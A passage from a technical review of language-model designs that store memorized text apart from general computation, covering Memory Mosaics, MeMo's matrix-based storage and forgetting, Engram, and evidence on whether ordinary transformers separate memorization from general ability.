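The designs so far give the model a separate place for what it learned in training. Zhang, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Mosaics*, rebuild the other side, in-context matching. Their network consists of associative memories that are empty at the start of each text and fill up as the model reads. Each one returns

output at position T = Σ wₜvₜ over earlier positions t, with wₜ proportional to exp(β k_T · kₜ)

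This is nearly the attention formula, but the value vₜ also depends on the token at t + 1, so the model computes it one step late, when that token is known. Suppose the text contains A B and then A again. At the first A, the model stores a key for A with a value that includes B, so at the second A it retrieves B directly. A memory mosaic can do this in a single layer, while an ordinary transformer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

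Zhang and colleagues argue that training also divides the work among the memories. Their demonstration predicts the positions of three moons from a record of where the moons have been. With periods of 4, 5 and 7 days, all three are back in the same arrangement only after 140 days. A single memory for the whole arrangement has to wait that long for a match. Three memories, one per moon, need only 7 days. (These periods are invented.)

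Both versions have three 3-by-3 matrices of complex numbers, which makes 54 trainable numbers. The version with one memory began to predict well only after the full cycle. The version with three improved each time another moon completed its orbit and was accurate after the slowest one had, even for moons whose periods weren't in the training data. It learned to assign one moon to each memory because training penalises errors at every point in the sequence, which favours whatever division gives good predictions soonest.

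This division was fairly easy to find because the input already listed the moons as three separate numbers. Setting all three matrices to the identity, which leaves the input unchanged, solves the task. Words don't come already separated into independent parts, so the moon task can't confirm Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that something similar happens in ordinary transformers.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in medium-sized language models, memory mosaics matched transformers on text like their training data and were better at learning from the prompt. In *Memory Mosaics at scale*, Zhang and Bottou (2025) trained a version with about 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It matched transformers on knowledge from training. On new tasks given in the prompt, it clearly outperformed them, even one trained on eight trillion tokens. A redesign can evidently improve the use of the prompt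 without improving or harming stored knowledge. But this isn't a dissociation, because it compares two architectures without removing anything from either. The mosaics' memories also start empty, so they can't supply a fact that the text doesn't contain. Such facts have to come from the trained weights, which may still mix them with other things.

### Writing text straight into a matrix

*MeMo* (Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2025) goes further than any of these designs by doing without gradient training. It gives each token a random vector and stores a text as a sum of outer products, as in a linear memory. From a sentence about "the mathematics and physics teaching diploma", for example, the model stores a key for "in the mathematics and" with the value "physics". Each of the four words makes up a quarter of the key, so "in the mathematics or" still retrieves "physics", with a weight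 of 0.75. Further layers combine short sequences into longer ones, so three layers with four-token windows can handle sequences of up to 64 tokens.

To forget a text, the researchers subtract the same outer products. No other part of the model has learned anything from the text, so nothing can have leaked as it does from sinks. But the subtraction changes only the last layer, which predicts the next token, and the earlier layers still hold their codes for the sequences. If another stored text contains "on the mathematics and physics", the forgotten phrase will also still retrieve "physics" at 0.75.

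The number of sequences that a single MeMo layer could store grew in proportion to its parameters, as the theory of linear memories predicts. But all the tests used random sequences. Zanzotto and colleagues couldn't run standard language benchmarks because their software wasn't compatible. MeMo has the cleanest separation of these designs but by far the weakest evidence that it can work as a language model.

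### From built-in memories to ordinary transformers

Engram shows that a large model can rely on a separate table for much of its factual recall without doing worse on the usual benchmarks. This doesn't imply that ordinary transformers have a similar component that researchers haven't isolated yet. Training makes use of a table when the architecture provides one, but an ordinary transformer has to store the same associations in its MLP and attention weights, and nothing in the training objective rewards keeping them together.

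The work on sinks, however, suggests that ordinary training doesn't cleanly separate memorized text from general ability. In ordinary models, Ghosal and colleagues could remove random strings of tokens with little damage, but removing natural stories harmed general ability more. They also prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent memorizes using the same directions that serve general prediction, even though a solution with separate directions exists.

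Even in the purpose-built models, the separation is a matter of degree. Garcia and colleagues' swappable MLPs worked alongside frozen attention matrices, but in models with memory layers or Engram, the rest of the network can also learn facts. General benchmarks only roughly estimate how many it learns. To measure this directly, one could train such a model on invented biographies, remove the memory, and use Allen-Zhu and Li's method to calculate how many bits the remaining network can recall.
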